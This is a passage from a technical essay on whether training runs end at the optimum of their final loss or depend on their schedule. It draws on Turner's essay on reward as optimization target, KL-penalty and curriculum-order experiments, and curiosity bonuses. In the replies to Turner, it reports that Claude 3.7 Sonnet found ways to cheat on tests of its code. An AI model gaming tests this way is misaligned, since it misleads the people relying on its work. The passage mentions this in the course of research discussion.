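where $R$ is the reward received. The average change is $\eta p(1-p)$ under both schemes. But if $p=0.01$, the first scheme changes the policy only once in a hundred choices, by $0.99\,\eta$, and the second changes it 99 times in a hundred, by $0.01\,\eta$. After 20 choices, the first scheme has an 82% chance of having changed nothing.

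On the tool view, the question of which loss in a schedule is the real aim doesn't arise. A developer who drops an entropy bonus late in a run hasn't changed their goal. Turner calls reward shaping the most prominent exception to the habit of treating rewards as ultimate preferences.

He also separates four things that people mean by a loss: the numbers a computer calculates during training, the idealised function in a theorem, the hope that the function represents some goal, and an agent's own desire for a low loss. He would keep the word for the first two and stop talking about losses that represent goals. Changing a coefficient changes the calculation and the function, but it changes a goal only if someone has already shown that the loss represents one.

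Turner also argues that we can learn nothing about real agents from the convergence theorems, because real agents don't explore in the way that value iteration does. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, passes the value of a distant reward back through every state that leads to it. If an extremely rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, an agent following the best policy would travel there to get it. The theorems' conditions do fail for large networks, as the annealing results showed, but Turner's conclusion goes too far, because the loss can still be used to predict roughly where a run ends when no theorem guarantees it.

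### Replies to Turner

*When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for programs that plan. If a program chooses moves by searching for high predicted reward, a change to the prediction can change its next move without any training. Similarly, turning down the exploration weight in Morere and Ramos's algorithm immediately changes which action it prefers, so here too the reward does more than produce updates.

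Turner has since limited his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, such as PPO. Many of the runs with entropy bonuses and KL penalties use such methods. He also noted in the original essay that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, so updates could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

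Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, retracted his review, and later reinstated it with a clarification. He thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely, and that this is compatible with Turner's argument that they don't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. His example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that found ways to cheat on tests of its code.

Another reader suggested that reward is the target of training but not of the trained policy. This distinction matters for the question about runs because most of Turner's evidence concerns the goals that policies acquire. He notes that evolution selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that aim at it. Fitness still explains a great deal about which creatures exist. Similarly, a loss could explain which policy a run produces, even if the policy doesn't aim to minimize it.

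*Optimisation* (2026) distinguishes between behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve an outcome and behaviour selected for achieving it. The schedule from Pontryagin's principle is predictive, because it is computed from sensitivities, which are estimates of how each setting affects the final error. The reward weights in Capture the Flag come mostly from selection. A gradient step is guided by predictions about the current loss only.

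### Predicting the end of a run from its losses

Even if a loss is only a source of updates, we can use it to predict where a run ends, just as we can use a map of a valley to predict where rain will collect, although the water has no goal. For example, with the loss $(x-1)^2$, gradient descent converges to 1 from any starting point and with any learning rate between 0 and 1, so we can predict the endpoint without tracing the updates.

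The final loss predicts the result less well when it has several minima or the run is short. In the example with two wells, it only narrows the result to two points. In the run that should end near 0.9, the loss has its minimum at 1 but the run stops at 0.63, so predicting the result also requires knowing the length of the run.

Sometimes a loss that nobody wrote down predicts a run's result much better than the losses the run uses. Suppose a run alternates between $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$ from step to step, with a learning rate of 0.1. It settles into a cycle between about −0.11 and 0.11, far from both minima. The average of the two losses, $x^2+1$, has its minimum at 0, in the middle of the cycle. Someone who looked only at the current loss would expect the run to head for 1 or −1, but adding up the updates would lead them to the average loss.

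Starting from the updates, as the tool view does, is right in this case, but the sum of the updates behaves much like a fixed objective. If the run spends 10,000 steps on one loss before switching to the other, the last loss predicts the result better than the average of the two.

Turner's own method is to ask which computations each update strengthens. For the robot, this gives a plausible story about recognising and collecting trash, but he says he isn't certain that gradient updates can legitimately be described this way. The method might reveal differences between two policies with the same loss. So far it gives no way to calculate how much a given change of schedule will alter the final network.

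## Whether the schedule changes where a run ends

Experiments are needed to determine how much a schedule changes the final network. Suppose two runs train on the same loss function in their last stage and differ only in the earlier stages. If only the final objective mattered, the two models should do equally well on that loss and behave alike, except where several solutions are equally good. If the earlier losses also matter, some difference should remain however long the shared last stage lasts.

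A fair test of whether task order matters has to give the runs the same final objective and the same total training on each task. A curriculum that ends on hard tasks has a different final objective from one that ends on easy tasks, and a model that has trained more on hard tasks may be better at them whatever the order. Few experiments keep both equal, and many effects that people attribute to order could come from a difference in one or the other.

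### A penalty that ends at step 80

*ReToolSQL* directly tests a temporary KL penalty. It trains a model to write database queries, and the model can run a draft, inspect the result and repair the query before it answers. The largest part of the reward depends on whether the final query returns the right rows.

The developers trained Gemma 4 E4B, the smaller of their two models, twice. In one run, a KL penalty towards the initial model had a coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and 0 after that. The other run had no penalty, so both used the same loss formula from step 80 onwards.

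The run with the early penalty was 2.09 percentage points more accurate when scored on the model's single most likely answer, and 1.96 points more accurate when scored on a vote among 16 sampled answers. Entropy started at 0.40 in both runs. Without the penalty, it fell to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy then stalled. With the penalty, it fell only to 0.20, and accuracy was still improving after step 100. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy by 3.33 points with the scheduled penalty, so the gain without it was only about 1.2 points.

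*ReToolSQL* reports no repeated seeds or error bars for this comparison. The test set has 1,534 questions, so 2.09 points is about 32 questions. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of the questions, the standard error from the choice of questions would be about 0.8 points, or 1.1 points at 20%. The gap is therefore probably not just due to the choice of test questions. But two runs can't show how much scores would differ between seeds with the same schedule.

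A penalty could affect a run even after it is removed, because of how the algorithm learns. For each question, the algorithm samples 16 answers and compares their rewards. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the trainer discards the question. When the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one correct answer. At 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%. A run that loses its rare correct answers early will learn from those questions about a tenth as often, and removing the penalty from both runs doesn't restore the lost answers.

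The discarding rule also complicates the comparison. It depends on the current policy, so the runs learned from different questions even after step 80, although their final losses had the same formula. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that an early penalty can change the result of a run of ordinary length. It is less clear whether the gap would persist with much longer training, though the run without the penalty had already stalled.

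The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, started with an entropy of only 0.17, which later fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. The schedule reportedly gave the best results for this model too, but *ReToolSQL* has no figures for training it without the schedule.

The ablations of entropy schedules are weaker evidence about the effect of the path, because the runs they compare ended with different entropy coefficients and so with different final loss functions. Baran and colleagues got nearly identical scores from a scheduled coefficient and a fixed one, and Ma found that small constant temperatures did well, as did decaying ones.

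### Curricula in both directions

Hacohen and Weinshall's image curriculum ended on the full training set and still did better than a random ordering. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur found clearer gains when the training budget was limited or the labels were noisy. More recently, researchers have tried to identify which part of a curriculum is responsible for the gains.

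In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used 12 synthetic tasks, such as reversing a sequence or completing a string of brackets. They made the tasks harder in 33 ways, for example by lengthening the sequence, and trained at three budgets, which gives 99 conditions with ten seeds each. Most of the models were small transformers trained from scratch, and the learning rate was constant.

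The curriculum is a mix of difficulty levels that changes during training. In a version with five levels, the first batches draw 64% of their examples from the easiest level and 1% from the hardest, and the last batches do the reverse. In between, the mix follows a Wasserstein path, which moves probability through neighbouring levels. Halfway from all level 1 to all level 5, for example, a Wasserstein path has only level 3, whereas a simple blend is half level 1 and half level 5.

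They compared this easy-to-hard run with several others:

| Compared with | Same final mix | Same exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same path reversed | No | Yes | Easy-to-hard better on the hardest level in 92 of 99 conditions |
| A constant mix with matched exposure | No | Yes | Easy-to-hard better on hard tasks, worse on easy ones, similar on average |
| A simple blend of the same two end mixes | Yes | No | Within 0.5 points on the hardest level at every budget |
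| The same end mixes with learned pacing | Yes | No | Easy-to-hard lower overall by 0.2, 0.9 and 0 points as the budget grows |

Ninety-two out of 99 is a very consistent result, but reversing the path also changes which tasks come last. The final batches of the reversed run contain almost none of the hardest tasks, and the test on those tasks comes immediately afterwards. Shin and Alvarez-Melis's evidence supports their conclusion that order matters beyond cumulative exposure, but it doesn't separate the benefit of learning easy tasks first from the benefit of finishing on hard ones. The comparison with the constant mix has the same problem, because its final batches also contain fewer hard tasks than those of the easy-to-hard run.

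The simple blend is a better test of the path, since it starts and ends exactly where the Wasserstein path does. Its average accuracy on the hardest level was 46.4%, 72.6% and 89.6% at the three budgets, against 46.3%, 72.1% and 89.7% for the Wasserstein path. On all levels together, the Wasserstein path scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. The blend still spends more time on the extreme levels than the Wasserstein path does. Shin and Alvarez-Melis give no intervals for these averages.

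On the hardest level, both curricula beat a uniform mix by much more than they differed from each other. Their advantage was about 6 points at the small and medium budgets and less than 4 at the large one, which fits the 2021 finding about limited budgets. But over all levels, the curricula and the uniform mix stayed within 1.2 points of each other, so the curricula mostly traded accuracy on easy tasks for accuracy on hard ones.

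Some paths with the same ends did fail badly. Shin and Alvarez-Melis varied the pace by placing step $k$ of $T$ at position $(k/T)^g$ along the path, with $g$ between 0.1 and 10. At $g=10$, a run has covered only 0.1% of the path halfway through its steps. When the mixes at the two ends were also very sharp, with nearly all the weight on one level, accuracy collapsed at both very fast and very slow paces. Such a slow run trains almost entirely on the easiest level until just before it stops, so its failure is more likely due to too little training on hard tasks than to a lasting effect of the path.

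### Stages that share an ending

Shin and Alvarez-Melis also ran two smaller experiments in which every run had the same last stage. In one, a model trained on one difficulty level and then another, while a control trained only on the second. The last stage was equally long for both models, and Shin and Alvarez-Melis measured how far into it each model first reached a given accuracy.

When the first stage was a fifth as long as the second, the fitted line for easy-to-hard pairs predicts that the model matches the control's final accuracy about 75% of the way through the last stage. When the stages were equally long, it predicts a match 2% of the way through, or 24% for pairs that end on the hardest level. These figures are rough because they come from adding typical coefficients. Early training clearly changes how quickly the model learns under the later loss. But the models with a first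 stage also had more training in total, and a faster start doesn't show that they would end in a different place.

The other experiment kept the total number of steps equal as well. Each model trained on an easy level, then through a middle stage, then on a target two levels harder. The middle stage was spent on the easy level, on the level in between, or divided between the two. Average accuracy on the target was 23.49% when the whole middle stage was on the easy level and 25.31% when it was all on the level in between. The increase was not perfectly steady across the five divisions tested.

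This is the study's cleanest evidence about the path, since the final loss and the length of the run are the same. The effect is 1.8 points. The models practised different levels in the middle stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. They were also far from having learned the target, with an accuracy of about 25%, so the experiment can't show whether the difference would last.

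### What the last block leaves behind

In a reinforcement learning study, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite practical conclusion about curricula. They trained a 107-million-parameter language model on synthetic stories about people who give, lend and break objects. Most questions ask for the state of an object or for a missing event. A question is deeper if more events affect the object, and more complex if the story contains more distracting objects and people.

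All the schedules used 220,000 training tasks. One mixed all difficulty levels throughout, and another covered the same levels from easy to hard in three blocks. Uniform mixing scored 3.7 points higher than the three-block curriculum when the blocks were ordered by complexity (95% interval 3.3 to 4.0) and 6.1 points higher when they were ordered by depth (5.7 to 6.5). A curriculum with more and narrower blocks scored even lower.

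The intervals are narrow because the test has 21,360 items, but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Each schedule had only one training run, and Zhu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as robust. They tested curricula only at this model size.

The easy-to-hard run kept more of its gains on hard tasks, and a hard-to-easy run kept more on easy ones. The researchers attribute this to recency, meaning that the last updates have the most influence because nothing later overwrites them. When they added 20% of older tasks to each block, performance improved mainly on easier tasks, which the easy-to-hard run would otherwise have forgotten.

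Recency explains these results well, along with much of what Shin and Alvarez-Melis found. In both studies, a run does best on the tasks in its last batches. The milder schedules in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* never drop a level completely, which may be why they reduce overall accuracy so little, while separate blocks give the model time to forget what it learned earlier.

Zhu and colleagues go further and argue against scaffolding, the idea that easy tasks prepare a model for hard ones, because uniform mixing has no preparatory phase and still performs better overall. That result doesn't rule out scaffolding, which could help on hard tasks while forgetting does more damage on easy ones. Separating the two effects would require ending every schedule with the same stage on the full mix.

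If recency fully explains these results, they are consistent with the view that a run optimizes its final objective. The easy-to-hard run ends on hard tasks and does well on them. The uniform run ends on a range of difficulty levels that covers more of the test than a curriculum's last block does, so it does better overall.

### Why order effects should fade

If two runs enter their last stage with different parameters and the last loss is convex (bowl-shaped), each gradient step multiplies the difference between their parameters by about $1-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the factor is 0.8, and after 50 steps only about 0.00001 of the difference is left. Training longer in the last stage therefore removes more of the effect of the earlier stages.

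How long that takes depends on the flattest direction that affects the model's behaviour. With a curvature of 0.001, the factor is 0.9999, and the difference takes about 6,900 steps to halve. In a completely flat direction, the difference never shrinks, and the runs end at different solutions with the same loss. A neural network's loss also isn't convex, so two runs can settle in separate wells, as in the tilted-curve example.

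A decaying learning rate removes a different kind of order effect. The earlier example alternated between the losses $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$, whose average has its minimum at 0. Here the run alternates in blocks of equal length for 1,000 steps, 500 on each loss, and its last block uses $(x+1)^2$. The learning rate either stays at 0.1 or falls linearly from 0.1 to zero.

| Steps per block | Final $x$, constant rate | Final $x$, decaying rate |
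|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.3 |
| 500 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With a constant rate, the last step alone contributes 20% of the final value of $x$, so the run ends near the minimum of whichever loss came last. With decay, later steps overwrite the large early ones and the last steps are small, so no single step contributes more than 0.9%. When blocks are short, a run with decay averages over many of them and ends at 0, even though the last loss has its minimum at −1. When each block lasts half the run, the average covers only the second block, and decay doesn't change where the run ends.

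Learning-rate decay weakens the influence of the most recent data and can strengthen that of the earliest. If a run has one early stage and then a long final one, decay makes the steps of the final stage smaller, which preserves more of what the early stage left behind. In the direction with a curvature of 0.001, a constant rate halves the difference left by the early stage in 6,900 steps, while a rate that falls to zero over the same steps leaves 71% of it.

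### Ten orderings at two learning rates

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested whether the schedule changes where a run ends, using the pretrained language model Qwen2.5-7B. The training data contained problems written under two incompatible conventions, both correct, with 864 examples of each. Chen trained the model on the same data in ten orders, for 324 steps each. The orders ranged from full shuffling, through alternating blocks of 1 to 54 steps, to all of convention A followed by all of convention B.

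Chen trained every ordering with three seeds at a constant learning rate and again with cosine decay, and measured the share of the model's correct answers that used convention B. Among the eight least blocked orderings, this share varied by 0.22 at the constant rate and by 0.04 with decay. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.023. With decay, nine of the ten orderings ended between 0.41 and 0.49, and the fully blocked one ended at 0.87.

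The pattern matches the example with two losses. Blocks of 54 steps were the most sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, and their result differed by about 0.32 between the two schedules. The result for the fully blocked ordering differed by about 0.02.

Chen also proves an approximate bound on how far the order can move the end of a run. If $\theta(T)$ is the endpoint and $\bar\theta(T)$ is the endpoint of a run on the average loss, then

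$$\big\|\theta(T)-\bar\theta(T)\big\| \;\le\; 2a(1-a)\cdot \tau\cdot \max_t \big\|\Phi(T,t)\,\eta(t)\,\Delta(t)\big\|$$

Here $a$ is the share of the data that uses convention A, and $\tau$ is the length of one full alternation. The last factor combines the learning rate $\eta(t)$, the difference $\Delta(t)$ between the two gradients, and $\Phi(T,t)$, which measures how much of a change made at time $t$ survives to the end. The ordering enters only through $\tau$, and the learning-rate schedule only through the last factor. Earlier work on incremental gradient methods had established the underlying mathematics, showing that decaying steps lead to a minimum of the summed loss, while constant steps lead to a cycle whose position depends on the order.

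The bound gives the direction of the effect, but Chen doesn't claim that it predicts the size. Three other mechanisms Chen preregistered failed. A second model, Qwen3-8B, didn't meet the preregistered criterion for the block-length comparison. The small spread under decay doesn't prove that order has no effect there, because the design couldn't detect differences that small. The evidence is good for one model and one kind of data, but weaker beyond them.

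The orderings affected which convention the model preferred much more than they affected how many problems it could solve. Across twelve runs of this kind, the share for convention B ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, while the sum of the two accuracies stayed within 9.7%. A test that accepts either convention would show almost none of this effect.

### Pretraining and order

In one of two studies of data order in pretraining that Chen cites, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 30 billion tokens. Their curricula beat random shuffling at a constant learning rate, but the advantage shrank under the usual learning-rate decay. This agrees with the fine-tuning result, which came from much less data.

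Elgaar and Amiri compared orderings across Pythia, a family of language models in several sizes, and found that effects on stability had largely disappeared by 410 million parameters. Chen counts this as support because the learning rate decayed. But it decayed the same way at every size, so decay can't explain why the effects faded as the models got larger.

Prior training may be the better explanation where models differ in how much they already know. Shin and Alvarez-Melis tested this by pretraining a small network on nine of their tasks before the curriculum began. With the least pretraining, the easy-to-hard run beat the reversed one by 13.5 points and the constant mix with matched exposure by 3.9. With five times as much pretraining, the gaps were 2.3 and 0.2 points. They narrowed partly because easy tasks were already close to 100%.

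They also fine-tuned three pretrained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school science and reasoning questions, with three seeds each. A uniform mix had the highest average accuracy on the hardest questions at every budget, with two ties. The easy-to-hard run never scored highest on hard questions compared with its reversed and exposure-matched versions.

At the other extreme, Chen describes experiments by LeDoux on small networks that learned modular arithmetic from scratch. Two fixed orderings reached 99.5% test accuracy from a training set that covered 0.3% of the possible inputs, but random ordering did not. Order seems to matter most when a model has little prior training and the learning rate stays high. Shin and Alvarez-Melis's main experiments mostly meet both conditions, and the two researchers don't report repeating them with a decaying rate.

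### The experiment that would settle it

None of these comparisons changes only the order while keeping both the final objective and the total exposure equal. The easy-to-hard, reversed and constant-mix runs in *Curriculum Learning as Transport* already have equal exposure. Adding an identical last stage to each, with the same task mix, batches and learning rates, would also give them the same final objective.

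The last stage should continue until the loss stops falling in every run. Researchers could record the gap between the runs when the last stage has lasted 1, 4 and 16 times as long as the curriculum. If the gap shrinks to the size of the differences between seeds, the early order only affected the speed of learning. If it levels off above that, the path changed where the run ended. The runs might also reach the same loss and still behave differently on new tasks, as models can when several optima tie. That would support only the version of the final-objective view that ignores ties.

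The number of seeds matters because the effects are small. If seeds differ with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a gap of 2 points four times out of five takes about nine seeds per schedule. It would also help to run the whole experiment with both a constant and a decaying learning rate in the last stage, since decay could preserve an early difference that a constant rate would remove.

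A KL schedule allows the same design. *ReToolSQL* used a KL coefficient of 0.005 for 40 steps and 0.001 for 40 more, which sums to 0.24 over the 80 steps. Reversing the two values gives the same total, and so does a constant 0.003 for 80 steps. All three schedules would end at zero, and the trainer would have to keep the same questions in every run instead of discarding some according to the current policy. If the runs then differed after long training, neither the final loss nor the total penalty could explain it. A fourth run with no penalty would show whether the early penalty still matters after long training or only keeps a short run from stalling.

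## Whether curiosity bonuses fade, and what agents learn when they do not

Unlike a scheduled KL penalty, an exploration bonus usually has no set step at which it ends. The final-objective view requires a run to end on the task reward alone, so either the bonus must shrink to zero by itself or the developer must remove it. Some bonuses do shrink to zero, though not always before the run ends, and others never do.

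### Which bonuses shrink

The count bonus $1/\sqrt{N}$ shrinks slowly as the number of visits $N$ to a state grows. With a weight of 1, it takes 10,000 visits to fall to 0.01, and most states in a large environment never get that many. If two actions differ by less than 0.01 in task reward, the bonus can still determine which one the agent chooses at the end of the run.

Many algorithms also reset the counts at the start of each episode. The bonus then shrinks during an episode and recovers at the start of the next, so it is as large in the last episode as in the first. The final objective of such a run therefore includes the bonus, even if the developer did not intend that.

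Curiosity rewards depend on a prediction error, which has two parts. If $\hat f$ is the prediction and $s'$ the state that follows, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - s'\|^2 = \|\hat f - \mathbb{E}[s']\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s')$$

The prediction error behind a curiosity bonus has two parts. One falls as the network learns. The other comes from the randomness of the environment, which learning cannot reduce. If the next state is a coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every flip. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the reducible part epistemic uncertainty and the irreducible part aleatoric uncertainty. They warn that a bonus that mixes the two may never diminish, and that it can then bias the final policy away from the best one.

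In random network distillation (RND), a network learns to reproduce the output of a second network whose random parameters never change. That output is a fixed function of the state, so the prediction error, which serves as the bonus, eventually becomes small in a familiar state even if what follows it is random. But implementations usually divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonuses vary, to keep its size steady. If every raw bonus fell to a tenth of its size and the estimate caught up, the agent would receive the same rewards as before.

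### The noisy television

The standard example of a curiosity bonus that never shrinks is the one an agent gets for watching television static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by placing a television in a simulated maze with a reward at the end and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning for agents with curiosity rewards, although some still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

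Whether the agent does better to keep watching depends on the weight of the bonus. Suppose watching gives a prediction error of 0.25 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent stands next to a goal that is worth 1 and ends the episode. Watching forever is worth $0.25/0.01 = 25$ times the weight, so taking the goal is better only if the weight is below 0.04. With a count bonus of weight 1 instead, staying in a state already visited $N$ times is worth about $100/\sqrt{N}$. After 10,000 visits this drops below 1, and leaving for the goal becomes better.

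The noisy-TV problem also occurs without a television. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) mentions a developer who encountered it in 2023 while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes are visually noisy. RND is less susceptible to noise but has a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and rarely scores. Agents that have used up the easy bonuses there tend to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls", probably because close encounters with a deadly skull are rare in their experience and so remain poorly predicted.

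An agent can also learn to dawdle in an environment with no noise at all. Forbes and colleagues tested this in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. It also received a bonus of $\alpha$ divided by the number of times it had visited its present position in that episode. If the agent has already been on a tile $n$ times and the goal is within reach, waiting $t$ steps gains more bonus than it costs in delay whenever

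$$1-\gamma^t \;<\; \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\frac{\gamma^k}{n+k+1}$$

With $\gamma=0.995$ and $\alpha=0.025$, waiting one step loses 0.005 in discounted reward and earns a bonus of $0.025/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has already visited the tile. Waiting therefore gives a net gain when $n$ is less than four. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.005$, it never does. In the first setting, the agent learned to reach the goal but took 62 steps on average, while the best agents in the same tests took about 36. It learned to take the extra steps because its bonus returned to full strength in every episode.

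### A bonus that measures what is left to learn

Caron and colleagues propose paying the agent for information about the environment instead of for surprise. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments, $p(\theta)$, and updates it after each observation. The bonus is the information gain, the fall in the entropy of that distribution:

$$\mathrm{IG} = H[p(\theta \mid \text{data so far})] - H[p(\theta \mid \text{data so far and the new observation})]$$

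They prove that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of how the environment behaves and what it rewards.

Suppose the agent initially considers every value of the coin's bias equally likely. The first flip is expected to yield 0.19 nats of information. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the next flip is expected to yield only about 0.005 nats, although it is as unpredictable as before, with a squared prediction error of 0.25. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore lose interest in a television showing static once it had learned that the pictures are random.

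The guarantee depends on the agent having good beliefs. Exact Bayesian updating is infeasible in most environments, so Caron and colleagues use approximations, including ensembles of networks whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. They report that an agent that plans ahead with these bonuses does substantially better on sparse-reward and purely exploratory tasks than the alternatives they tried. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a run of ordinary length reaches the required certainty, so in a large environment the agent may still be collecting the bonus when training stops.

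Caron and colleagues also note that adding a weighted bonus to the task reward can be read as solving a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task reward while collecting at least a set amount of bonus. This minimum would be similar to the entropy floor in soft actor-critic. But a bonus that fades to zero eventually falls below any positive minimum, and an algorithm that raised the weight whenever the agent fell short would then raise it without limit. The constrained reading therefore fits lasting bonuses better than fading ones.

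### What a bonus leaves behind in the value estimates

The effect of a bonus can persist after the bonus stops, because a learner such as DQN has built its value estimates from the total reward, including the bonus. Morere and Ramos object to this persistence and add that it can leave the agent stuck going back and forth between neighbouring states.

Suppose an action has an estimated value of 1, all of it from past bonuses, and the alternative has a true value of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further try that gives no reward multiplies the estimate by 0.9. The learner has to try the worthless action seven more times before the estimate drops below 0.5.

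Value estimates left over from old bonuses fall much more slowly when two states' estimates depend on each other. Suppose two neighbouring states both have estimates of 1 from old bonuses, and moving between them gives no reward. Each estimate is then updated towards the other, discounted by 0.99. One update changes the estimate to $1 + 0.1\,(0.99-1) = 0.999$, so each takes about 690 updates to halve. Meanwhile the learner keeps moving back and forth between the two states, although neither gives a bonus any longer.

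Stored experience adds to the delay. If an algorithm saves each bonus with the transition that earned it, the agent keeps training on bonuses it would no longer receive. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave their DQN agents a replay buffer of a million steps, so a bonus, if saved there, could affect updates up to a million steps after the visit. PPO discards its data after use, but its value network still has to unlearn the old estimates.

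None of this changes the optimum of the final loss, so with enough further training the estimates would settle at their correct values. The errors left by the bonus matter when training stops soon after the bonus does.

### Giving the agent the counts

Creus Castanyer and colleagues keep the bonus but add the visit counts to the policy's input. They compare agents that receive the same bonus with and without that input.

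The first tests had no task reward. In three mazes of 32 by 32 cells, agents with access to the visit counts generally covered more of the map than agents without it. The same held in a three-dimensional game world of 120 by 120 units with lava, water and jump pads, where visits were counted on a 24 by 24 grid of squares. Another test checked whether the agents used the counts. Trained agents received a false table in which every cell but one had been visited, and they went straight to the remaining cell.

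Another test added a goal to one of the mazes, 75 coordinated actions away, with no other reward. No agent reached it without a bonus. With a count bonus alone, results were well below the best possible, and the policy-gradient agents came close to the best possible result only when they also received the counts. Even a PPO agent with memory, which could in principle have kept count itself, gained from receiving them. Each result comes from six seeds.

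Images require a substitute for counting. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used E3B, which compresses each image to a vector $\psi$ and pays

$$b = \psi^\top C^{-1}\psi, \qquad C = \sum_{\text{visited}} \psi\psi^\top$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions the agent's experience in the episode has covered. If every state had its own direction, the bonus $b$ would equal one over the number of visits to the state. The policy received this matrix, with 512 rows and columns, as input. In Procgen-Maze, where each episode has a new layout and new graphics, agents with E3B reached the goal consistently only if they received the matrix. In MiniHack, a simpler set of generated rooms, E3B solved the task without this input.

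These tests support the claim that agents optimise a changing bonus better when they can predict it. They are less informative about fading, because the bonus stayed in the loss throughout. An agent that optimises task reward and bonus together more effectively will do better at the task when the bonus leads it towards the goal, as in these mazes, but would do worse when the bonus leads it away, as at the television.

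### One policy to explore and one for the task

Decoupled training uses two policies. One receives the bonus and collects experience, and the second, which developers intend to use, learns from that experience using the task reward alone. The second policy's loss never contains the bonus, so the bonus does not have to fade, though it still affects what that policy learns through the data.

Using separate policies for exploration and for the task has drawbacks. The task policy learns from the exploring policy's behaviour, so its estimates are poor for actions that the exploring policy seldom takes. The exploring policy still has to learn from a reward that changes during training.

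Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared their method with DeRL, a decoupled method that Schäfer and colleagues devised in 2021. The test was DeepSea, a square grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and goes either left or right. The agent reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1, only if it goes right every time. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, so the best possible score is 0.99. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes on a grid of size 10 and once in a billion on a grid of size 30.

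| Grid size | DQN, decoupled | DQN, with counts | PPO, decoupled | PPO, with counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that its method does better on the harder grids, but this rests almost entirely on the DQN results. PPO shows no clear pattern, and with A2C, another policy-gradient method, the decoupled version scored higher at four of the five sizes. The standard deviations for DQN with counts on the three largest grids are about 0.3, so even the DQN result is uncertain. Neither method solves the largest grid. The table does show that a policy can learn from a bonus that never enters its own loss, at least on small problems.

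### Bonuses across Atari

For several years, researchers judged exploration bonuses largely by scores on Montezuma's Revenge. Taiga, Fedus and colleagues questioned this practice in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020). They added each of the popular bonuses, including pseudo-counts, curiosity and RND, to the same learning algorithm and tested them on the whole set of Atari games. They compared the bonuses with epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action some of the time.

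The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge. On the other games known for difficult exploration, they gave no meaningful gain over random actions, and the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than random actions on the easy games. Tuning the settings on the easy games did not change this, and training for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help on the hard ones. Taiga and colleagues suggested that changes in network architecture might explain much of the apparent progress.

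Later work has shown that bonuses can help across the whole set of Atari games if the agent can reduce their weight. Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. It learns a family of policies, from highly exploratory to purely task-driven, and a separate mechanism chooses which to favour as training proceeds. That fits the damage Taiga and colleagues found on easy games, where an agent with a single policy and a fixed bonus weight keeps exploring even when it doesn't need to.

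### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Instead of waiting for a bonus to fade, one can deduct it later. The first general conversion of this kind comes from Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The agent receives the bonus $F_t$ as usual until the last step of the episode, $N-1$. At that step it receives

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n-(N-1)}F_n$$

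which cancels everything paid so far, with interest to offset the discounting. Suppose an episode has three steps, the discount factor is 0.9, and the first two bonuses are 1 and 0.5. The last reward is then $-(1/0.81+0.5/0.9)=-1.79$. Seen from the start, it is worth −1.45, exactly the opposite of the $1+0.45$ that the agent collected.

The proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. Count-based bonuses, curiosity and RND meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what follows, does not.

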